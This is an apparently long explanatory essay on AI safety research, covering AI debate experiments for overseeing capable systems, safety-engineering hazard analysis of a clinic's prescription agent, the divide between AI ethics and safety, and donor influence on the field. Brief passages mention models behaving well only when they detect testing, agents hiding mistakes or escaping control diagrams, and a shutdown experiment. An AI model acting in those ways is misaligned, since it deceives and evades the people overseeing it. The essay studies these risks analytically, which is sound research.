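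If it is harder to defend a lie in a debate than to expose one, honesty is the best way to win, and people can supervise machines that know far more than they do. But a prejudiced judge might reward whichever system appeals to their prejudice, and training would then make systems better at doing so. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would improve the decisions of judges above some level of ability and worsen those of weaker judges, but they did not know which group most people belonged to.

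No AI system could hold such a debate in 2019, so they suggested that people take the machines' place. Two debaters who know the answer argue in front of a judge who doesn't, and one of them has to lie. They tried this with a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the debaters could see, and each debater could show the judge a single pixel. The honest debater still won most games, by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture.

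Debates between experts were harder to run. In one about theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert didn't realise what had gone wrong. In the next debate the judge could ask questions, and everyone who judged it chose correctly. According to Irving and Askell's *AI safety needs social scientists*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, the company was also hiring full-time social scientists for this research.

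### What the debate experiments found

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the trials that OpenAI ran in late 2019. Debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Ordinary debates were unreliable even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided questions, pretended not to understand, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case.

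The team therefore made the debaters narrow their dispute to one small claim. The team also let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who wouldn't know which answer had since become convenient. An AI company can easily copy an AI debater. In the experiments with people, a second player on the same side stood in for the copy.

These rules helped, but Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that they could not solve one problem. A liar can build a long argument that contains a mistake nobody can find. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 1%. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and a liar could say the same about a sound argument. Irving and others had already raised this problem in theory, and the trials showed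 that human liars could often create it on ordinary physics questions.

Researchers at New York University and elsewhere then tested debate on questions about long science-fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story. Quotations from the story made the workers more accurate, but adding an argument for each answer did not. The group's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes, but the results were no better.

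In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed the setup so that judges could not read any of the story but could question the debaters for as long as they liked, with a small penalty to their score. Most of the debaters were students from the university's debating team. For comparison, judges also talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

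By 2026, AI systems could do the debating. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject.

| Experiment | Debaters | Comparison | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
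|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | Story and quotations only | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | One unreliable adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same judges before the debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, because the questions and judges differed. But debate seems to help most when the debaters know something that the judge can't look up, as would be the case with a very capable AI. The debaters' skill matters too. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of students, debate was no better than a single adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used 30 human judges, found that more persuasive AI debaters made the judges more accurate.

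None of the results in the table reached OpenAI's 90% target. The 57.6% in the newest experiment is only a little better than a coin toss, though a single AI adviser did not help at all. Judges whose confidence after the debate was at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

Voting may help. If three judges are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority will be right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 35.2% of the time, so voting also magnifies bad judgment. In Carro and colleagues' groups, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Letting the judges talk it over made almost no difference.

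Companies might prefer to use cheap AI models as judges, but results for these models were mixed. GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges did better when they relied on physical evidence, but that no kind of reasoning protected them from arguments that exploited their biases. Irving and Askell worried about this danger, which could grow as AI systems become more persuasive.

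### Why such experiments are still rare

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers of every kind wanted more studies of people than they were doing. They rated from 0 to 4 how much various obstacles had affected them. Lack of time had the highest average rating, 2.6, followed by lack of money at 2.3 and difficulty finding participants at 1.8.

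A study of people using AI can cost hundreds of times as much as a purely computational paper. After losing a grant, one researcher had to abandon such a study because it would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

Attitudes matter as well. Compared with social scientists, technical researchers saw less advantage in studying people and worked with other disciplines less often. One student reported having to disguise research on society as ordinary AI research because a supervisor cared only about improving benchmark scores. Most survey respondents were recruited through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and the interviewees had volunteered. Researchers who see no point in studying people probably ignored the invitation, so the real resistance may be greater.

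The survey also suggests why AI safety in particular was slow to study people. Respondents saw less advantage in human studies for distant dangers than for present ones. Researchers can't interview people harmed by a machine that doesn't exist yet. Irving and Askell proposed a way around this, which was to have people debate in place of AI systems.

Money for the work is now available. The UK AI Security Institute's research fund, the Alignment Project, includes cognitive science among its research areas, and the UK government advertised grants of up to £1 million each. The institute calls the psychology of the judgments used in training "strikingly under-examined". But Bo and colleagues cite the fund as one whose emphasis on technical topics may discourage social scientists from applying.

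### How a safety engineer analyses a system

Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson, an American engineer, helped investigate. The software had faults, but an older model with some of the same faults had hurt no one, because it had separate hardware that blocked overdoses. The Therac-25's designers had removed that hardware and trusted the software, so programming errors alone don't explain the accidents.

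Leveson later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers use this method to look for ways people and machines might fail to keep a system within safe limits, even if every part works as designed.

Imagine a clinic that uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions for lithium, a psychiatric drug. Too much lithium is poisonous, and the kidneys remove it from the body, so a safe dose can become dangerous if a patient's kidneys begin to fail. The agent reads the patient's record and recommends a renewal, a doctor approves it, and a pharmacy supplies the drug. The analysis has four steps:

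1. **Decide what must not happen.** A patient must not keep taking a dose that their kidneys can't handle. A patient who needs lithium must not go without it.
2. **Draw a diagram of who controls what.** The managers set the doctor's workload, the doctor approves the agent's recommendations, and the clinic sends orders to the pharmacy. Blood tests and messages from patients should bring information back.
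3. **Ask how each instruction could be dangerous.** The table below does this for the instruction to renew.
4. **Work out why that might happen.** The causes can be anywhere in the diagram, including the managers' office.

| What goes wrong with the instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A stable patient runs out of lithium and becomes ill |
| Someone gives it when it is unsafe | The clinic renews the drug although the patient's kidneys are failing |
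| It comes too early or too late | The clinic renews the drug a day before a worrying test result arrives |
| It continues too long or stops too soon | Automatic renewals go on after a doctor has lowered the dose |

In the second row, the patient had a blood test in hospital, but the hospital keeps its results in a database that the agent can't read. The agent's recommendation is reasonable given the record it has. The doctor sees the same incomplete record and has 200 renewals to approve in an hour, or 18 seconds for each, so the doctor approves the recommendation.

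A simple calculation would have made this look unlikely by assuming that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If the agent makes a dangerous recommendation once in 100 cases and the doctor catches 95% of them, one in 2,000 reaches a patient. But when both rely on the same incomplete record, the doctor may catch almost none, and the true figure could be close to one in 100.

The engineer would therefore tell the clinic to block any renewal without a recent kidney test, obtain the hospital's results, and give the doctor fewer cases. Testing the agent's medical knowledge would not have revealed the problem, and a more intelligent agent with the same record might not have solved it.

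### Did AI safety ignore this knowledge?

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argued in 2022 that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. A safety analysis also has to cover the people who use the system, those it affects, and the organisations around it. He thought Leveson and her colleagues had learned this from decades of accidents, and that AI developers risked learning it again through accidents of their own. Roman Yampolskiy had called for AI safety engineering about a decade earlier, but he hoped for proofs about the machine itself.

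In 2023 Shalaleh Rismani and her colleagues asked 30 people who worked on AI in industry about STPA and an older method that lists the ways each part of a system can fail. They found that the methods could bring some order to companies' rather haphazard checks for social harm, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving business. Rismani also co-wrote Bo's paper, which lists system safety among the subjects that AI safety researchers took up after critics complained that the field was too narrowly technical.

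The early neglect is understandable. The philosophers worried about a machine that could outwit its operators, and a rule about kidney tests would not stop such a machine. Software companies were also used to releasing a product and repairing it later, which aircraft manufacturers can't do.

A more serious reply to Dobbe is that engineers know what each pump in a reactor is for and roughly how often it breaks, whereas a language model has no complete specification. People use the same model to write poems, run companies' computers and advise patients, so nobody could list all its dangerous instructions. A small change in wording can change its answer, and a new version may replace it before engineers finish analysing it. A model might also behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

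This is a good argument against methods that depend on known failure rates. It is weaker against STPA, because the engineer can treat the model as a part that might give any instruction and then ask what would stop the dangerous ones. Researchers in AI control do something similar when they assume the worst about a model. But STPA starts from a diagram of who controls what, and a very capable agent might find a route that isn't on the diagram, so hazard analysis is useful for such a system but can't be the only defence.

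AI developers have already borrowed one important tool from safety engineering, the safety case. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators write safety cases. The operator has to explain why its platform is safe, instead of waiting for an inspector to find a fault. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework called for the company to review a safety case internally before releasing any model that had reached certain thresholds of dangerous ability.

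Safety cases also give social scientists something specific to test. In 2025 Marie Buhl, Irving and two colleagues sketched one for an AI trained through debate that would do research inside an AI company. One of its main claims was that a system good at winning debates is mostly honest. That can be true only if judges usually recognise the honest side, and so far the experiments with human judges have given only weak evidence that they do.

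### The social scientists who joined AI ethics

Irving and Askell mainly wanted people who could design controlled experiments. A sociologist who studied how a welfare office's software treated claimants fit more obviously into AI ethics, where interviews and fieldwork were already common. AI systems were doing visible harm by the mid-2010s, so there were also victims to talk to.

The two fields have remained largely separate. Of the 6,442 conference papers that Roytburg and Miller examined, about 45% dealt only with safety, 46% only with ethics, and 9% with both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If two groups of equal size chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. The links between the fields depend on very few people and papers, with 5% of the papers providing more than 85% of the links.

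The separation may be less complete than these figures suggest. About half the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller counted shared authorship rather than citations, because citations are a poor guide to whether people work together, but researchers who never write together may still read one another's work.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety researchers wrote more about what future systems might do. Both groups worried about opaque models, results that others could not reproduce, and weak governance. The comparison probably exaggerates some differences, because the ethics papers came from two conferences and most of the safety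 papers came from a list of laboratories and individual researchers.

Those shared worries are the best argument for bringing the fields together. In the lithium example, an ethicist might ask whether the agent refuses renewals more often when patients write in poor English, while a safety researcher might ask whether it would hide a mistake from the doctor. Both would need to see how the agent reaches its decisions, and they could use the same diagram of the clinic.

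Critics on each side have reasons not to work together. Some ethicists argue that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people AI is already hurting, and some blame the donors for this. Some engineers answer that a demand for "justice" is too vague to build into a model. The engineers have a point, but a clinic can test a requirement to refuse renewals equally often to patients with good and poor English. The ethicists' complaint is harder to answer, because a shared research project won't settle how much a future catastrophe matters compared with harm today.

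A full merger could also hide such disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about conferences where the two groups share a building but talk past each other. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that attempts to connect the groups at the 2026 conference "didn't quite work". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with problems that both fields already study, which seems more realistic than asking either field to adopt the other's priorities.

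## Do a few donors steer the research?

A few donors do steer the research to some extent. They decide which subjects get money and which newcomers can afford to enter the field, and some of them also pay for political work. There is much less evidence that their money changes what researchers believe or find.

Critics accuse donors of choosing the topics, choosing the people, and buying political influence. All three accusations could be true without any researcher giving up an opinion. Suppose a donor who worries about deceptive AI pays a researcher who already wanted to study it. The grant produces more research on deception, but the researcher hasn't changed topics. The donor has steered that researcher only if the researcher would have studied something else given the same money without conditions.

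### Choosing the topics

Donors openly favour certain subjects. Coefficient Giving expects to provide over half of this year's donations. In *Project Tailwind* (2026), it invites founders to work on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Its staff publish a list of projects they want to fund, and they automatically filter out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, according to Manifund. A smaller fund, run by the organisation behind LessWrong, pays only for research on corrigibility, one of MIRI's old subjects. More than 100 people applied to its first round, and eight shared $132,000.

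Several large funders also make it hard for researchers to propose other ideas. Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't answer most of the proposals it receives. A researcher with an unusual idea may have to wait for a grantmaker to notice it.

Every funder, including government science agencies, has to choose what to fund. The complaint is more serious if the donors' choices push other problems aside. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that human extinction seems a neutral concern because hardly anyone disputes that it would be bad. In AlgorithmWatch's view, this apparent neutrality draws attention to imagined catastrophes with huge hypothetical numbers, and away from present harms that are harder to measure.

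Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute distributed Musk's money, gave critics a good example in 2023. An interviewer asked him about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

The quotation comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which also tries to measure the shift by using language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by subject. Safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to about 1,300 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

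The definitions explain part of this contrast. The models had to put each paper in a single category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so they would have counted most papers on racial bias as ethics, whoever paid for them. They also received only titles and abstracts, which rarely name a funder. The figures therefore show that safety research has grown quickly and mostly doesn't address race, but they can't show that donors caused either.

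The donors' best reply is that they paid for this research when public agencies would not. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that governments answer to voters and businesses to shareholders, so philanthropists are freer to take risks when the outcome is uncertain. This is a good explanation of why private money came first, but the same freedom worries critics because voters can't remove a donor.

Donors have also paid for research on subjects that companies neglected. For example, Coefficient Giving funds work at Redwood Research on AI control, a subject missing from the company papers that Delaney and colleagues examined. In this case donors influenced the field's topics, probably for the better.

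### Choosing the people

The evidence of donor influence is stronger for training. Coefficient Giving helps fund MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety and accepts 4–7% of applicants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that more than 80% of former MATS scholars now work full time in AI safety and security. They make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. A donor who pays for training can therefore influence whom other employers hire.

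But most people who apply to MATS presumably already want to work on AI safety. To find out how much the programme matters, someone would have to follow the applicants it narrowly rejected.

Donors also choose who judges the applications. Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen evaluators, including Yudkowsky, Soares and Habryka, who have worked on AI risk for years and know many of the likely applicants. They are well qualified to spot good work but may be slow to notice a mistake that the whole community shares.

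*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, is the best-known academic version of this criticism. An epistemic culture is a group's way of deciding what counts as knowledge. They interpreted the community's writings and practices in four areas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might meet the community's arguments on a forum, get career advice from people who accept them, and later publish research that the same forum discusses. Members then take the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

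This kind of study can show how ideas might spread without much challenge, but not how much the money contributes. Most academic specialities also have their own training programmes, meetings and funders. Prize competitions are mixed evidence too. The FTX Future Fund chose the question for its competition and would have judged the answers, but it offered the prizes to people who could change its mind.

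Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, and the philosopher Émile Torres concentrate on ideology. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas about intelligence from early eugenics, and that most of their supporters dream of creating a superhuman AI. In Silva's summary of the argument, the hope of utopia and the fear of apocalypse go together. A machine powerful enough to remake the world could also destroy it, so believers want to be the ones who build it.

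This may help explain why some donors have both funded safety research and invested in AI companies. But a belief's origins don't show whether it is true. Turing and Wiener worried about losing control of machines decades before effective altruism existed, and a researcher can share that worry without wanting a utopia or accepting anything eugenicists believed.

Tuna has answered the charge of ideology differently. She told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that most of Coefficient Giving's funding partners are not effective altruists and that there "isn't one right answer" about how to do the most good. But most of the partners' money has gone to global health, which makes her answer less reassuring about AI.

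### Do grantees and donors disagree?

Some grantees criticise their donors in public, which they would be foolish to do if donors insisted on agreement. An evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund published a long attack on the fund's methods. MIRI accepted millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving and now campaigns to stop the kind of AI development done by OpenAI, which Coefficient Giving also funded.

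However, a few outspoken grantees can't show that the others feel free to speak, because people who keep quiet for fear of losing money leave no record. Other grantees may also have noticed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, three days after announcing a grant for him. It cited his public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". A donor has every right to avoid supporting someone whose remarks it finds offensive, but the decision also reminded other grantees that their opinions could cost them money.

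The donors don't agree with one another either. Tallinn wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, while Buterin prefers faster progress on defences and distrusts plans that give a few people control. In November 2026 Buterin argued with Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger and one of Lightcone Commons's evaluators, about what employees of leading AI companies should do if they think their employers may be building something that could end the world. Alexander opposes a proposal that they resign at once and warn governments and the press. He wants the more careful companies to get well ahead of the others and use their lead to make AI safer. Buterin (2026) replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalistic plans for winning the AI race, because both assume that the good side should hurry.

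A researcher rejected by one donor may therefore find another. But nearly all the major donors think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so someone who wants to show that the danger is exaggerated would have far fewer places to apply.

### Buying political influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places fellows in government. Horizon denied promoting any particular policy. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were supporting AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association. Congress lacks technical experts, so its members may welcome the help. But even if fellows receive no instructions, they may have learned what to worry about from people the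 donor also funds.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, went much further in November 2025, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruist billionaires, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried (Fortune, 2025). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture. She has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it, and she traces much of their money to a few donors.

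Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated, though Bankman-Fried's fund had collapsed three years before Sacks wrote. Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow from her work, because people can distrust AI out of fear for their jobs or privacy, without a billionaire's prompting. According to the news summary site Briefly, Open Philanthropy rejected the apocalyptic description of its views and emphasised AI's potential, which answers the charge of pessimism but doesn't address the charge of influence.

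Sacks's $1 billion was also a poor measure of political spending, because it covered efforts to study existential risk as well as efforts to reduce it. Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 has the same problem. Its total of about $2.9 billion is more than four-fifths of the $3.5 billion in Manifund's database of AI safety funding, so it very probably includes a lot of research and training. A grant to test whether a model can write computer viruses, for example, is not political spending. To estimate political influence, someone would have to count only lobbying and campaigning, and leave out transfers between funders and money that donors have only promised.

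Some spending is hard to put on either side of that line. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit close to the AI safety movement, plans to give $10 million to newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). This could pay for investigations that newspapers can't afford. But even if Tarbell never interferes with a story, its staff will decide which newsrooms get more money to cover AI.

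Some other political gifts have little to do with AI. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna promised $20 million to Democratic groups during the 2016 election. This may help explain why people around Trump distrust them, but it isn't evidence about their AI grants. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. That gift is more relevant because Public First supports AI safety and Amodei runs a company that new AI laws would regulate.

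So some donors do pay for political influence, as do AI companies and their executives, and voters have good reason to ask who is paying in both cases. But a think tank's lobbying is weak evidence about whether a laboratory with the same donor does honest experiments.

### Company money in AI ethics

Critics had already made similar complaints about AI ethics, where much of the money came from technology companies. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in The Intercept in 2019 that companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable rules. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies with the tobacco industry and examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. Among the professors whose funding they could trace, most had received money from large technology companies,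 and so had most of those who worked on AI ethics.

The Abdallas faced the same difficulty as the critics of AI safety, because a professor can take a company's money without changing a conclusion. Gebru's own case is stronger evidence. In 2020 she lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said she resigned. An employer can tell a researcher to withdraw a paper, which a foundation usually can't do, although it can refuse to renew a grant.

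A company that sells AI also has a financial interest in research about its products. Most early donors to AI safety had less to gain. MIRI's supporters in 2004, for example, were unlikely to profit from a theory of friendly machines.

Ethics researchers also depend on foundations. Gebru's research institute opened in 2021 with support from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. She had already been publishing on bias for years, so there is little reason to think those foundations made her care about it. The same reasoning should apply to AI safety researchers who held their views before they received a grant.

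### Donors who own AI shares

Some safety donors now have a financial interest much like an AI company's. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round. Macroscopic invested in the first two, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder leads the team that will choose its safety grants.

A grant can be small compared with what its results might cost the donor. A donor with $1 billion in AI shares might consider a $500,000 grant for research that could lead to strict regulation. If the regulation reduced the value of the shares by 10%, the donor would lose $100 million, or 200 times the grant. Even a donor who plans to give the whole fortune away has a reason to hesitate, because the loss would leave less for other causes.

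It isn't always clear which policies would serve such an interest. Strict rules might hurt a large AI company, or they might protect it from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. Donors can also act against their interests. Tallinn supports PauseAI Global, whose campaign would presumably reduce the value of his AI investments if it succeeded.

Staff who move between funders and companies create a further tie. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that investigated the beliefs about AI behind the funder's choice of causes. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Carlsmith (2025) says he showed his post about the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but was speaking only for himself. A grantmaker who may want a job at an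 AI company could find it awkward to fund that company's harshest critics, though there was nothing improper in Carlsmith's move, and Anthropic gained someone who had thought hard about the dangers.

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies because some important safety work happens there. Without a special rule, these investments would create a conflict of interest. For example, it might own part of a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents while funding a think tank that wants a law requiring such software. If the law passed, Coefficient Giving's shares would rise.

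In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would normally give any shares it receives from investments in AI and biosecurity companies immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. According to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will by default keep a financial interest in the companies. Coefficient Giving expects to make several hundred million dollars of such investments by the end of 2027, but nobody knows what the shares will eventually be worth.

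The policy deals well with the conflict in the monitoring example, but it covers shares from Coefficient Giving's own investments, not the fortunes of its funders. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to another non-profit in 2025, but they may have other investments that depend on AI. The words "by default" also allow exceptions.

Coefficient Giving already supports the same charity, which leaves a less obvious gap. In August it provided $212 million of a joint $276 million grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the donated shares later raised $100 million, Coefficient Giving might decide that the charity needed $100 million less from Good Ventures. Good Ventures would then benefit from the shares almost as if it had kept them.

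In practice the benefit would probably be smaller, since the charity says it could use $4–5 billion of new money over six years. Coefficient Giving also seems eager to spend more on malaria. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has committed an additional $2 billion to GiveWell's malaria grants over 2027 and 2028.

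The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. The companies therefore can't threaten to withdraw funding over research that embarrasses them. Because Astralis has well over a dozen donors and none dominates, no single donor can easily impose a favourite subject.

As Manifund describes it, the rule doesn't mention outside investors, so someone who made a fortune from Anthropic shares without working there could apparently still contribute. The groups that Astralis supports can also take AI-company money from someone else. The rule doesn't prevent a dozen independent donors from sharing the same beliefs and funding the same kind of research. It could also become expensive if Anthropic's employees give away as much as people expect.

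The OpenAI Foundation couldn't adopt either policy without giving up most of its wealth or refusing its own money. A more practical remedy would be to let people outside OpenAI choose the safety grants. Similarly, a public institute runs the UK government's Alignment Project, a fund that accepts money from AI companies.

### How to tell steering from agreement

The most direct evidence of steering would be a grant agreement that let a donor approve results before publication, or an email asking for a different conclusion. None of the criticisms described here appears to rest on such a document. Subtler influence would be harder to find, but researchers could look for it by comparing similar people with and without grants.

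Suppose reviewers rate 200 applicants almost equally, and half receive grants to study deceptive AI while half don't. Before the competition, 30 people in each group worked on the subject. Two years later, 60 of the winners do. If 55 of the unsuccessful applicants do too, the subject was becoming popular anyway, and the grants explain only about five of the increase of 30 among the winners. If only 30 of the unsuccessful applicants do, the grants probably account for the whole increase.

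Even then, the winners might have wanted to study deception all along and lacked the money. The funder should therefore ask every applicant beforehand what they would do with the same sum and no conditions. The donor has steered those who name one subject and then work on another because a grant requires it. But some people may change only how they describe their work, as with the relabelled projects in Musk's 2015 programme.

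Funders already have some of the necessary records. In the open round Manifund hosted in 2026, 58 applications won a reviewer's endorsement but no money. They would make a useful but small comparison group, though reviewers may have liked them less than the applications that were funded.

The collapse of FTX offers another way to test this, because many researchers lost funding for reasons unrelated to their work. If most of them stayed with the same subjects, they probably believed in the work, but if they moved to whatever the next funder wanted, money had more influence on their choices. Coefficient Giving invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, so a comparison of their research before and after the collapse would have to allow for those who quickly found a similar donor.

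Funders could also steer the results of research, not just its topics. Because critics at Google DeepMind could rerun Palisade's shutdown experiment, readers can judge the dispute over it without knowing anyone's motives, even if they suspect that each side found what suited it.

Independent checks of alignment research may be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. Navaie was the only assessor, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations. A donor who wanted to answer the critics could pay researchers they don't otherwise fund to repeat the most important experiments.
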